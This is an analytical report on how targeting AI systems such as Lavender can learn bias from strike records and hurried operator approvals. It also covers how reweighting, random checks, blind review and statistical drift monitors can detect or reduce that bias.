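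*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the error from retraining a model only on the cases it accepted has no general limit. In the paper's example, everyone in a population would repay a loan, but the model accepts only one type of applicant, which makes up a tenth of the population. The accepted applicants all repay, so retraining on them pushes the model's parameter to one end of its range, where the model is as confident in that type as its settings allow. Retraining on the full population would push the parameter to the opposite end. The gap is as large as possible after a single update, even though the population has not reacted to the model.

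Some targeting errors are also more likely to be noticed than others. A fighter whom the system misses may reveal himself by attacking, but a civilian whom it wrongly flags may have no way to prove the mistake, especially after a strike. An army that learns mainly from the errors it notices will therefore tend to lower the threshold for flagging someone.

### When a strike supplies the label

The record of a strike is an unreliable label for the system to learn from. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on decision software in courts and social services, explains that recorded outcomes are proxies for what the developer wants to know, and that the decision itself can determine which outcome people observe. A strike is an extreme case because it destroys much of the evidence about who the person was, and the person can no longer answer questions.

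Armies have sometimes filled this gap by presuming that men of a certain age in a specific place are lawful targets. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on counterinsurgency and drone warfare that examines this assumption. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in May 2012 that the American method of counting casualties in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. The US Director of National Intelligence denied in July 2016 that the government counted every such man near a target this way. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the underlying records.

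Investigations can correct a strike record, but they need time and access. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials first said that it had stopped an attack by Islamic State, and the Pentagon called it a mistake 19 days later, after journalists had investigated. A system retrained every day on strike records would have learned from the wrong label many times by then. Most places where drones strike also have far fewer reporters than Kabul had, so errors there are less likely to be corrected.

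A presumption that the dead were combatants can turn uneven investigation into bias. Suppose an army's strikes kill 35 combatants and 15 civilians in a city, and the same numbers in the hills. The army records everyone killed as a combatant unless an investigation shows otherwise.

| | City | Hills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians killed | 15 | 15 |
| Civilians whom investigators identify | 10 | 1 |
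| Recorded combatants | 40 | 49 |
| Civilian share in the records | 20% | 2% |
| True civilian share | 30% | 30% |

The records make the system look ten times more accurate in the hills, and 14 civilians killed there enter the training data as examples of combatants. The next version may give higher scores to people who resemble them. An officer who sets thresholds from past errors may also choose a lower one for the hills, because so few errors are recorded there. Both changes would lead to more strikes in the hills, which have the fewest investigators. Better measurement based on the same records would not help.

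If the presumption that the dead were combatants covers only men of military age, the label depends partly on age and sex, and the model can learn to predict age and sex instead of combatant status. A safer rule is to record unexplained deaths as unknown and keep them out of training. That removes the false labels, but the remaining cases still come mostly from places that investigators can reach.

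No army appears to have said publicly whether it trains targeting software on strike records. The example assumes that such training would apply the presumption, which is based on a reported counting practice that officials have partly denied.

### When training on a model's own outputs stays bounded

Growth without limit is not inevitable. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models that train partly on data they have labelled themselves, as happens when machine-written text ends up on the internet and in later training sets. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model, and that training on a given dataset adds at most $\delta$ to the bias already in it. The total growth then stays below

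$$\frac{m + k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is half a percentage point and people and the model label equal numbers of examples, bias can grow by at most one percentage point. The limit rises to five points if people label only one example in ten, and to 50 points if they label one in a hundred, which is too high to offer much protection. If people label none, the formula gives no limit.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its outputs. The paper finds that models which behave like samplers are more stable. Suppose 70 per cent of canvas-covered trucks in the training data were military. A sampler-like model labels about 70 of the next 100 as military, so the proportion in the data stays the same. A model that always picks the likelier category labels all 100 as military, and the next version learns that every canvas-covered truck is military. Targeting algorithms with a fixed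 threshold are closer to the second model. Making them choose at random would stabilise the statistics, but it would be an absurd way to decide whom to attack, so random choice could be used only to label training data.

The bound also assumes that the human labels add information from outside the loop. If people label only the pictures the system selects for them, their labels correct its mistakes about those pictures but provide no information about the rest.

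Other work asks what happens when the population reacts to the model, as fighters do when they avoid a watched road. According to an earlier result that Valdrighi and colleagues build on, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the population changes when the model does, $\beta$ how sensitive the training gradient is to changes in the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply curved the loss is. Retraining can therefore settle if the population reacts only mildly to the model. But the proof assumes that every case gets a label, and a stable model can still make far more errors about one group than another.

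### Reweighting and random checks

The obvious fix for the two districts is to divide each one's detections by its share of the search hours. Statisticians do this by giving each observation a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that it would enter the data. The river district gets 60 per cent of the hours, so its six detections count as 10. The hills get 40 per cent, so their four detections also count as 10. With this correction, new data move the split towards 50:50, and the river district's share falls from 60 to 55 per cent in five rounds.

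Ensign and colleagues do the equivalent with a filter that discards records. If police go to an area 90 per cent of the time, the filter drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. Users don't need to see inside the program or change it, because the filter changes only its inputs. In their simulations, PredPol's allocations then fluctuated around the right share. However, in the two-district example, the filter would discard about half of the new detections and need about 20 rounds to reach 55 per cent.

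Both versions correct for how often somebody looked at an area, but not for mistakes about what was there. If the software mistakes tractors by the river for military trucks, reweighting preserves those false detections. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) makes a related criticism of the policing remedies, saying that they address feedback loops from arrest data but leave bias from other sources in place.

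Reweighting also fails where $p$ is zero, because there are no observations to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the missing condition "strict overlap", meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail for selective labels, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew.

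Random checks can help reveal this bias. An army could reserve 10 of its 100 hours in each round for these checks and split them evenly between the districts, whatever the software recommends. The time needed to detect a difference between the districts depends on its size. If detections arrive independently, telling a rate of 0.12 an hour from 0.10 with reasonable confidence takes about 2,200 hours in each district, or 440 rounds at five hours each. Telling 0.30 from 0.10 takes about 40 hours in each district, or eight rounds. Random checks can therefore expose a large skew within a campaign, but they will probably miss the slight one that started the loop.

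Some methods try to work without deliberate randomness. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between decision-makers. If cases reach analysts more or less by chance and one analyst orders more checks than another, the extra checks provide information about people whom the other analyst would have ignored. This stops working if all the analysts follow the same software. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree, which helps only if the experts do not share a prejudice.

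Valdrighi and colleagues accept that some labels will stay missing. For each unlabelled case, they set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a positive label, then train the model against the worst value in that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full labels would have produced, and in their lending experiments the two were close. The bound is useful only if somebody can justify narrow limits, and for an unknown man in a valley, the justifiable range might cover most of the interval from 0 to 1.

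### Random surveillance and random strikes

A bank can repair its data by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse, at the risk of losing the money. The military equivalent, attacking people at random to find out who they were, would plainly violate the rule of distinction, so $p$ must stay at zero for anyone whom forces would never choose to strike. Reweighting strike records therefore cannot show what the system would get wrong about those people.

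Developers need labels that record whether a person was a combatant, and they can get these without attacking the person. Drones can watch randomly chosen roads, and patrols can check randomly chosen vehicles. This provides labels for some of the people the system ignored, although video alone does not reliably show whether someone was a combatant.

Armies can also investigate past strikes chosen at random, instead of waiting for a complaint or a newspaper story. In the example with 50 deaths in the hills, a random sample of 20 would include six civilians on average, compared with one in the whole official record. That would be enough to show that the 2 per cent figure was badly wrong. The investigations would cost money and might put investigators in danger, but no civilian would face an additional attack. Where investigators can't travel safely, the sample will have gaps, and an army should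 treat those deaths as unknown instead of assuming that they resemble the rest.

Random surveillance also carries risks. SIPRI notes that collecting data that better represent a local population may require more surveillance of that population, which would reduce its privacy. The surveillance could also endanger civilians more directly. If 900 civilian trucks pass during the random hours and the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, 45 drivers become possible targets because of a check meant to make the system fairer. An army could prevent this by using the random hours only to measure and train the system, not to nominate targets, but commanders would find that rule hard to keep if a random flight found a rocket launcher.

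## Operators' approvals as training data

Random checks and strike investigations are slow and expensive. Analysts who use a decision support system already produce something like a label each time they approve or reject a recommendation, and developers can collect these labels at almost no cost. Analysts pressed Project Maven's "train AI" button to report mistakes, but an analyst approves a recommendation so that an attack can go ahead, and any use of the approval in training is a by-product.

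An approval is independent evidence only if the analyst would probably have refused a wrong recommendation. Let $a$ be the share of correct recommendations that reviewers approve and $b$ the share of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

If reviewers approve everything, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the odds stay the same. Their approvals may matter for who is legally responsible, but as training data they are equivalent to pseudo-labels.

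### A list of 100 people

Suppose a system lists 100 people as members of an armed group, but 10 are not. Hurried reviewers approve all 90 members and 9 of the 10 non-members. Here $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.9, so the odds that a listed person is a member rise only from 9:1 to 10:1. Of the 99 approvals that developers receive, 9 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the original list. If they count approvals as successes, they will also calculate the system's accuracy as 99 per cent when it is actually 90 per cent.

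The nine remaining errors will probably resemble one another, because they all passed the same check. Suppose the reviewers confirmed only that each person was a man, and the error they caught was a woman. The other nine are men who carry a phone that once belonged to a member. Three real members on the list also carry such phones. All 12 men come back from review labelled "member", although only a quarter of them are. The next version will treat carrying such a phone as near-certain proof of membership and give a higher score to every man who does. Nine random errors would do less damage, because they would not all share the same feature.

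Automation bias makes wrong approvals more likely. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs despite contradictory information. Hurried review can make the bias worse. A reviewer who checks only that the people on the list are men finds one error and may conclude that the system hardly needs checking. A thorough check would find ten errors and keep the reviewer alert.

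### What a Unit 8200 officer said in public

The main public case is the Israeli military's ranking of people in Gaza. In a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, an officer known as Colonel Yoav described a system that takes a list of people whom intelligence officers have already incriminated and finds other "dangerous people" who resemble them. He headed the artificial intelligence centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. His unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

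Yoav also spoke of using intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. This is the closest any official has come to describing approvals as training data, but "feedback" could mean anything from automatically collected approvals to analysts complaining in a meeting about a misleading feature.

He also said that the unit had updated and upgraded the system about 150 times during an operation in Gaza in May 2021. The fighting lasted 11 days, so the unit made an average of nearly 14 changes a day. Israel Defense doesn't break these down, but some may have been retraining and others software repairs or new data.

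A former military official told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that a related aim was to train AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". A model trained this way learns to reproduce officers' decisions, whether or not those decisions are right. Once officers approve whatever the model lists, their approvals train it to repeat its own output.

### Learning from known members only

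Human Rights Watch identifies the method in Yoav's talk as positive-unlabelled learning. The model learns from some known members (the positives) and a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. Human Rights Watch loosely calls this second group "negative", but it also contains the members the army is trying to find.

Developers can train a model to estimate $g(x)$, the probability that a person with features $x$ is on the list of known members. They want $f(x)$, the probability that the person is a member at all. The usual assumption is that the known members are a random sample of all members, so every member has the same chance $c$ of being on the list. Then

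$$g(x) = c\,f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}.$$

For a ranking alone, developers do not even need to know $c$, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

The assumption fails if some members are easier to discover than others. In an invented town of 5,000 men, 500 are members and the army knows of 100 of them, so $c$ is 0.2. Half the men use their phones heavily and half use them rarely, and a tenth of each half are members.

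| | Heavy phone users | Men who rarely phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Members | 250 | 250 |
| Known members, if the army's list is a random sample | 50 | 50 |
| Model's estimate of the share who are members | 10% | 10% |
| Known members, if the army finds them mostly through phones | 90 | 10 |
| Model's estimate of the share who are members | 18% | 2% |

In the second case, the model rates a man who phones often as nine times more likely to be a member than one who rarely phones, although the true share of members is the same in both groups. The estimates still average 10 per cent, so the total number of predicted members looks right. An army that discovers members by intercepting calls should expect this kind of error, and intercepting more calls will not correct it.

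Approvals can make the bias worse. The system will mostly list heavy phone users, and each one a reviewer approves counts as a known member in the next round of training. This is the selective labels problem again, because nobody reviews the men who rarely use their phones.

The method also assumes that the known members really are members. Suppose the town has 200 civil defence workers, none of them members, and somebody has put 20 on the list. A tenth of the workers are then "known members". If the developers still divide by 0.2, the model gives each of the 200 a 50 per cent probability of membership, five times the true rate among the men in the table.

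### What anonymous officers said about Lavender

Yoav did not use the name Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender's use in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 comes from anonymous sources.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli site Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system listed about 37,000 people.

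About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand. They found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, who described himself as "a stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and only confirmed that the target was a man.

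The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking that the target is male cannot detect this mistake. Other officers mentioned mistakes involving relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers, as it did in the invented town. Those labels would have been wrong before any hurried reviewer saw a result.

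The Washington Post's investigation drew on more than a dozen people, two of whom said that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some colleagues in the Gaza division attacked people without any such confirmation. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that mainly proposes buildings and other structures, could take from three minutes to five hours.

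Both investigations report that at times the only check was whether the target was a man. Their agreement makes the claim more credible, although both publications may have interviewed some of the same people. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also calls the reporting highly limited and difficult to verify.

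The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret even if the officers remembered it correctly. +972 Magazine describes the result sometimes as affiliation with Hamas and sometimes as membership of its military wing, which is a narrower category. It is also unclear whether the staff who checked the sample could see Lavender's scores. If they could, some of the 90 per cent may come from staff deferring to the machine. Sample size is probably a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way.

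A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors. This assumes the sample's error rate still held when the list was at its longest, but a longer list usually contains weaker cases.

### The military's replies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these accounts. A spokesperson told +972 Magazine that no such kill list existed and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Meyer, the military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

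In a longer statement on its website, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. It says a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. The military also argues that such tools reduce errors by bringing relevant information to the analyst more efficiently.

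The denial to the Guardian is hard to reconcile with Yoav's talk. The military may distinguish between finding people who resemble known militants and predicting that they are militants, but a score for likely membership would blur that distinction. The account of the required steps is easier to reconcile with the anonymous testimony, since an army can have a careful rule and fail to follow it under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly consistent, arguing that Lavender's lists could be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined each person afterwards. The dispute is therefore largely about whether they did.

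Neither side has disclosed whether the military retrained Lavender during the war, how often it did so, or whether approvals went back into the training data. The IDF says that the database is "regularly updated", which could just mean that staff add new phone numbers. One officer quoted by +972 Magazine said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would have left little time for repeated retraining. However, the 150 updates in 2021 suggest that the unit could change its software quickly. The evidence that approvals were hurried is testimony that the military disputes, and their use as training labels is only a possibility.

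### A lower threshold and a more lenient model

The senior officer who described the 20-second checks also said that, on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". By this account, people widened the list, which did not require the model to learn anything.

Suppose a Hamas fighter scores 75 and a teacher with a second-hand phone scores 65. With a threshold of 70, only the fighter is on the list. If an officer lowers the threshold to 60, that adds the teacher, and restoring the old threshold removes the teacher. Suppose instead that developers retrain the model on hurried approvals, and the teacher's score rises to 85 while the fighter's stays at 75. Any threshold low enough to list the fighter now lists the teacher too. To fix this, the developers have to correct the labels and retrain the model, or go back to an earlier version.

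An army can limit threshold changes by deciding who may make them and recording each one, but a model can still become more lenient because of the labels it trains on. Clean training data will not stop an officer from lowering the threshold when commanders demand more targets.

Training can also make the effects of a temporary threshold change permanent. If reviewers approve the teacher while the threshold is 60, and that approval is used as a training label, the next version may list similar people even after the threshold returns to 70. Developers could prevent this by storing the score, threshold and model version with each approval, and by keeping approvals made under a lowered threshold out of the training data until somebody has checked them.

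The officer also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that police and civil defence personnel then appeared on the list. This could be another way of describing a lower threshold, or somebody could have changed the labels, which would have changed the model itself. According to an analysis published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, broad or ambiguous categories make a system's outputs systematically wrong. Developers can correct such errors only after somebody has decided who counts as a member.

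### Better forms of feedback

In a blind review, the analyst sees a person's intelligence file without the system's score, mixed in with files on people the system did not list. If half the files are on unlisted people, an analyst who approves everything is easy to spot. The analyst's decisions also provide labels for people whom nobody would otherwise have examined. But a blind reviewer can still repeat the system's mistake if both rely on the same wrong data, such as a file that wrongly links a phone to a militant.

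**Recorded reasons.** The analyst writes down the evidence for a decision, preferably before seeing the score. If the only recorded reason is that a voice on the phone was male, developers can see that the approval is worthless as a label for membership. They can also find and remove every label that depended on the phone register if they later discover it was out of date. But under pressure, analysts may copy the system's explanation or paste the same sentence each time.

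A second source can expose an error in the data if it obtained its information separately. In an invented example using the list of 100 people, each human source confirms 80 per cent of the real members and 30 per cent of the errors.

| Check | Real members confirmed (of 90) | Errors confirmed (of 10) | Share of confirmed labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried approval | 90 | 9 | 9% |
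| One human source | 72 | 3 | 4% |
| Two independent sources | about 58 | about 1 | 1.5% |
| Two reports from the same informant | 72 | 3 | 4% |

The last row is easy to mistake for the one above it. Former officials told the Washington Post that intelligence reports for senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, so a commander could take a report based on Lavender as separate confirmation of Lavender. The Post also describes soldiers who matched photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A correct match confirms that the man in the house is the man in the database, but it provides no new evidence that he belongs to Hamas. Some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people they matched were still active members.

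One argument for relying on the machine is that grief and exhaustion impair judgement, and blind review cannot remove them. The senior officer said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the machine's labels also come from people, and a consistent system repeats their mistakes.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At five hours each, it takes 185,000 hours, or more than 600 hours for each of the roughly 300 soldiers who, according to the Post, staffed the target operation early in the war. Reviewing a random sample of 300 people at the slower pace would take only five hours per soldier. Developers could get good training labels from such a sample, but the army would still have to verify every person it meant to attack.

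People the sources do not confirm should go back into the data as unknown rather than as civilians. In the row with two independent sources, about 32 of the roughly 41 unconfirmed people are real members. Even the confirmed people will not be a random sample of members, because informants know some neighbourhoods and families much better than others.

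## Detecting drift and bias in the field

Blind reviews and independent sources can produce good labels, but only slowly and in small numbers. An army that frequently updates its software also needs to check between reviews whether the system has got worse. Several monitoring methods work with few labels or none. The table applies four methods to changes on the road used in the earlier examples.

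| Change | Compare new pictures with the training data | Run a frozen copy beside the updated model | Retest on a fixed set of verified pictures | Check new cases against the ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow falls and errors rise | Detects it | Only if the model has adapted to the snow | Only if the set contains snow | Detects it |
| An update raises the scores of canvas-covered trucks | Misses it | Detects it | Only if the set contains such trucks | Detects it, but late |
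| The enemy requisitions civilian trucks | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if checkers learn who is using the trucks |

### Comparing new pictures with the training data

The easiest monitor to run needs only images. It reduces each image to a single number with a fixed function, such as the uncertainty of the model version that passed the acceptance tests, and compares the numbers from the field with those from a reference set. It can start on the first day of use because nobody has to label the images.

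An alarm from such a monitor means that the inputs have changed, which may or may not matter. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to receive more young adults, the inputs change but the predictions become easier. If a new microbe makes children very ill, the inputs look the same but the predictions get worse. The requisitioned truck is like the second case, because its picture is the same as before and only its status has changed. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) explains that most traditional tests look for changed inputs and assume that the link between inputs and labels stays the same.

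### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose an analyst compares each week's pictures with the reference set, using a test that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks when nothing has changed. The probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ weeks is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40 per cent after ten weeks and 93 per cent after a year. If the analyst instead pools all the data since activation for each test, the tests overlap and the probability rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100 per cent.

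An analyst who plans exactly 52 checks can use a stricter criterion for each. A system that receives pictures continuously has no planned number of checks, so it needs a sequential test, which stays valid however often somebody looks. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, built one around an imaginary gambler who bets that something has changed:

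1. Before activation, developers calculate a score for each picture in a reference set.
2. Each new picture gets a rank $p$, the share of reference scores that are no higher than its own. If nothing has changed, the ranks average about 0.5.
3. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each picture, the gambler chooses a bet $\eta$ between −1 and 1, positive for a high rank and negative for a low one, based on earlier ranks.
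4. The picture arrives and, leaving aside a scaling constant, the gambler's money is multiplied by $$1 + \eta(p - 0.5) - |\eta|\epsilon.$$
5. The alarm sounds when the money reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a tolerated false-alarm probability $\alpha$ of 5 per cent.

The term $\epsilon$ allows for the uncertainty that comes from a limited reference set. At the researchers' settings, it is about 0.039 with 1,000 reference pictures and about 0.12 with 100. The gambler makes money in the long run only if the average rank differs from 0.5 by more than $\epsilon$.

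Suppose the gambler always bets 1 and the first four ranks are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.95. The money goes from 1 to 1.36, then to 1.58, 1.36 and 1.92. If these four ranks kept repeating, the alarm would sound at the 18th picture.

The test limits false alarms because, while nothing changes, the bets are at best fair and gamblers hold no more than 1 unit on average. If more than one gambler in 20 ever reached 20 units and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if the analyst checks after every picture. This assumes that the reference set is representative to within $\epsilon$. At these settings, the chance that it isn't is up to 10 per cent, which raises the overall limit to 14.5 per cent.

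The reference set must also stay fixed. Older versions of the test add every new picture to it, so pictures taken after a change gradually make later ones look normal. Tests that compare a stream only with its own past can also miss early changes, as Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They ran such a test 50 times on data whose mix of categories had changed enough to cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent. Only a small fraction of the runs detected the change when it came early in the stream, and a change that was there from the start left no signal.

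Shaer and colleagues' test detected damage to photographs faster than the standard version when its fixed reference set held about 500 pictures or more. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference set fixed, but calculates the exact probability of each possible next rank from the ranks so far.

A long quiet period slows detection, because the gambler keeps losing small amounts and must then win them back. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured this with artificial data. Shaer and colleagues' test typically took 24 observations to detect an immediate change, but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times, so that one who begins just after the change has no losses to win back.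 After 8,000 undamaged photographs, their test typically needed 51 damaged ones to raise the alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier test.

They also prove that some slowdown is unavoidable if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit. Older procedures such as CUSUM limit only how often false alarms come, and their delay does not grow with the waiting time. That may well be the better bargain for a targeting system, since a late alarm can cost lives and a false one often costs only an inspection. (Pausing an air-defence system during a raid would be an exception.)

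### Running a frozen copy beside the updated model

An input test should not take its scores from the model that is adapting. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), Bar, Shaer and Romano applied a betting test to an image model's uncertainty about damaged photographs, with the alarm set to go off when an imaginary gambler's money reached 100. The money grew to as much as $10^{200}$ with the original model but eventually levelled off with an adapting one. It levels off when the model's uncertainty looks normal again, either because the model has adapted well or because it is now confident in wrong answers. *The Premise Is the Problem* likewise reports that when a forecasting model adapts to a lasting change, its own monitor can miss the change, while the frozen original gives a clearer signal.

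Comparing the updated model with a frozen copy can also show what the updates have changed. Both models receive every picture, and the system records each case in which their outputs differ.

Suppose 1,000 trucks pass. The frozen copy flags 60 and the updated model flags 70, which looks like a small difference. But they agree on only 45 of the flagged trucks, so 15 are flagged only by the frozen copy and 25 only by the updated model. Patrols check these 40 trucks:

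| | Military | Civilian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged only by the updated model | 5 | 20 |
| Flagged only by the frozen copy | 12 | 3 |

The updated model has 17 more false positives than the frozen copy and misses 7 more military trucks. Reviewers can establish this without checking the other 960 trucks, because both models classify them the same way. Both may be wrong about many of those trucks, so the comparison does not give either model's total error rate.

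Setting an alarm threshold is harder here, because every useful update causes some disagreement between the models. Developers could measure the disagreement rate when they accept an update, say 2 per cent, and ask for an inspection if it reaches 4 per cent. They should count newly flagged and newly ignored trucks separately, and break down both counts by district. If the models disagree about 12 per cent of trucks in the hills but only 2 per cent of those by the river, that difference is an early warning of possible bias creep, and developers can detect it without labels.

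A frozen copy can also help show whether a model has collapsed. Lim and colleagues point out that without labels nobody can tell whether a model predicts one category all the time because it has collapsed or because the data contain little else. If a convoy is passing, a frozen copy that still works in those conditions should also classify most of the trucks as military. If only the updated model does so, collapse is more likely. The comparison becomes less useful as the copy ages. After a winter in the snow, the updated model may be right in most disagreements.

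Running two models also takes about twice the computing power, which a small drone may not have. The operators can instead replay the drone's recordings through both models after it lands.

Some label-free monitors measure disagreement without keeping a frozen copy of the model. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) describes AETTA, which runs the adapting model several times with random parts switched off and estimates its accuracy from how often the results differ. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer in every run would therefore look accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents another disagreement-based method, designed to ignore harmless changes. Its detection rate varied noticeably from one run to the next, so it needs careful tuning.

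### Retesting every version on verified cases

Developers can keep a set of correctly labelled pictures and test every new version on it. If the set contains the relevant cases, this detects forgetting and new errors that a better average would hide. Developers can set an alarm for when the error rate exceeds a limit or when a version gets any picture wrong on a list of critical ones, such as marked ambulances. An unchanged model gets the same result every time, so frequent retesting does not cause false alarms.

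Testers can miss failures in situations that the test set leaves out. Kapusta and colleagues accept that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect. The set also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If developers try 50 candidate versions and release the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, so they need a second set that they use rarely.

Retesting a model on known cases shows how it handles them, even if nobody understands how its parameters have changed. Colijn and Podar object that self-adapting weapons may change beyond what operators can monitor, because nobody can measure what they don't know to measure. Their objection is fair where the test set has no relevant pictures.

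A weapon that learns on board would have to carry the test set and pause to run it. A smaller check might fit more easily. The method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) periodically reclassifies a stored bank of examples and calculates the share that falls into the most common category. If nearly the whole bank ends up in one category, the model has collapsed. This check would not detect a model that had only become worse at recognising ambulances.

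Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, combined a fixed set of labelled pictures with unlabelled pictures from use. Suppose the model is uncertain but correct on 4 per cent of the fixed set, and uncertain about 30 per cent of pictures in the field. If it is uncertain but correct on no more than 4 per cent of the field pictures, at least 26 per cent of its outputs there are wrong. The method subtracts a further margin for chance, averages the estimate over the whole period since activation, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

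The researchers used the fixed set of 1,000 labelled pictures to recalculate the boundary between "certain" and "uncertain" for each version of the model, because methods such as Tent make it more confident over time. In the main tests they tolerated a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate and a 20 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The researchers tested the monitor with four adaptation methods on four streams of images. On heavily damaged photographs, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every method. It also went off when errors rose too far on school yearbook portraits that were more recent than those in the training data. It correctly stayed off for undamaged photographs, and for satellite images on which errors rose slowly but remained within the tolerance. The researchers then set the learning rate far too high, which made a model collapse and put every picture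 in one category. The monitor detected this shortly afterwards, although it relied on the collapsed model's own uncertainty.

The monitor failed on methods that adapt only a network's last layer, until the researchers replaced uncertainty with the distance between each picture and the model's typical example of a category. It also depends on an assumption about uncertain answers that nobody can verify without labels from the field.

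The settings would be too loose for targeting. With a tolerance of 5 points, a false positive rate could double from 5 to 10 per cent without counting as a violation. Averaging the error rate since activation also delays detection. If the rate jumps by 10 points after 1,000 batches, the average does not exceed the tolerance until another 1,000 have passed.

### How many verified cases an error rate needs

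Fresh ground truth is the only one of the four kinds of information that can reveal every change in the table. To measure a false positive rate, checkers have to verify non-targets, including those the system ignored. The usual formula for detecting a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 5 to 8 per cent, $n$ is about 480. The system would flag about 24 of 480 non-targets at the old rate and 38 at the new one.

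That calculation is valid for only one look at the data. For continuous monitoring, the gambler can bet on errors instead of ranks, multiplying the money by 1.6 for each non-target that the system flagged and by 0.968 for each one that it did not flag. The bet is fair if the system flags 5 per cent of non-targets. If the rate is 8 per cent from the start, the money reaches 20 units after about 400 verified cases on average. If the rate rises to 8 per cent only after 1,000 cases at 5 per cent, the gambler will typically have just a thousandth of a unit left and need roughly 1,250 more cases to reach 20, unless the army uses a remedy like Liu and colleagues'.

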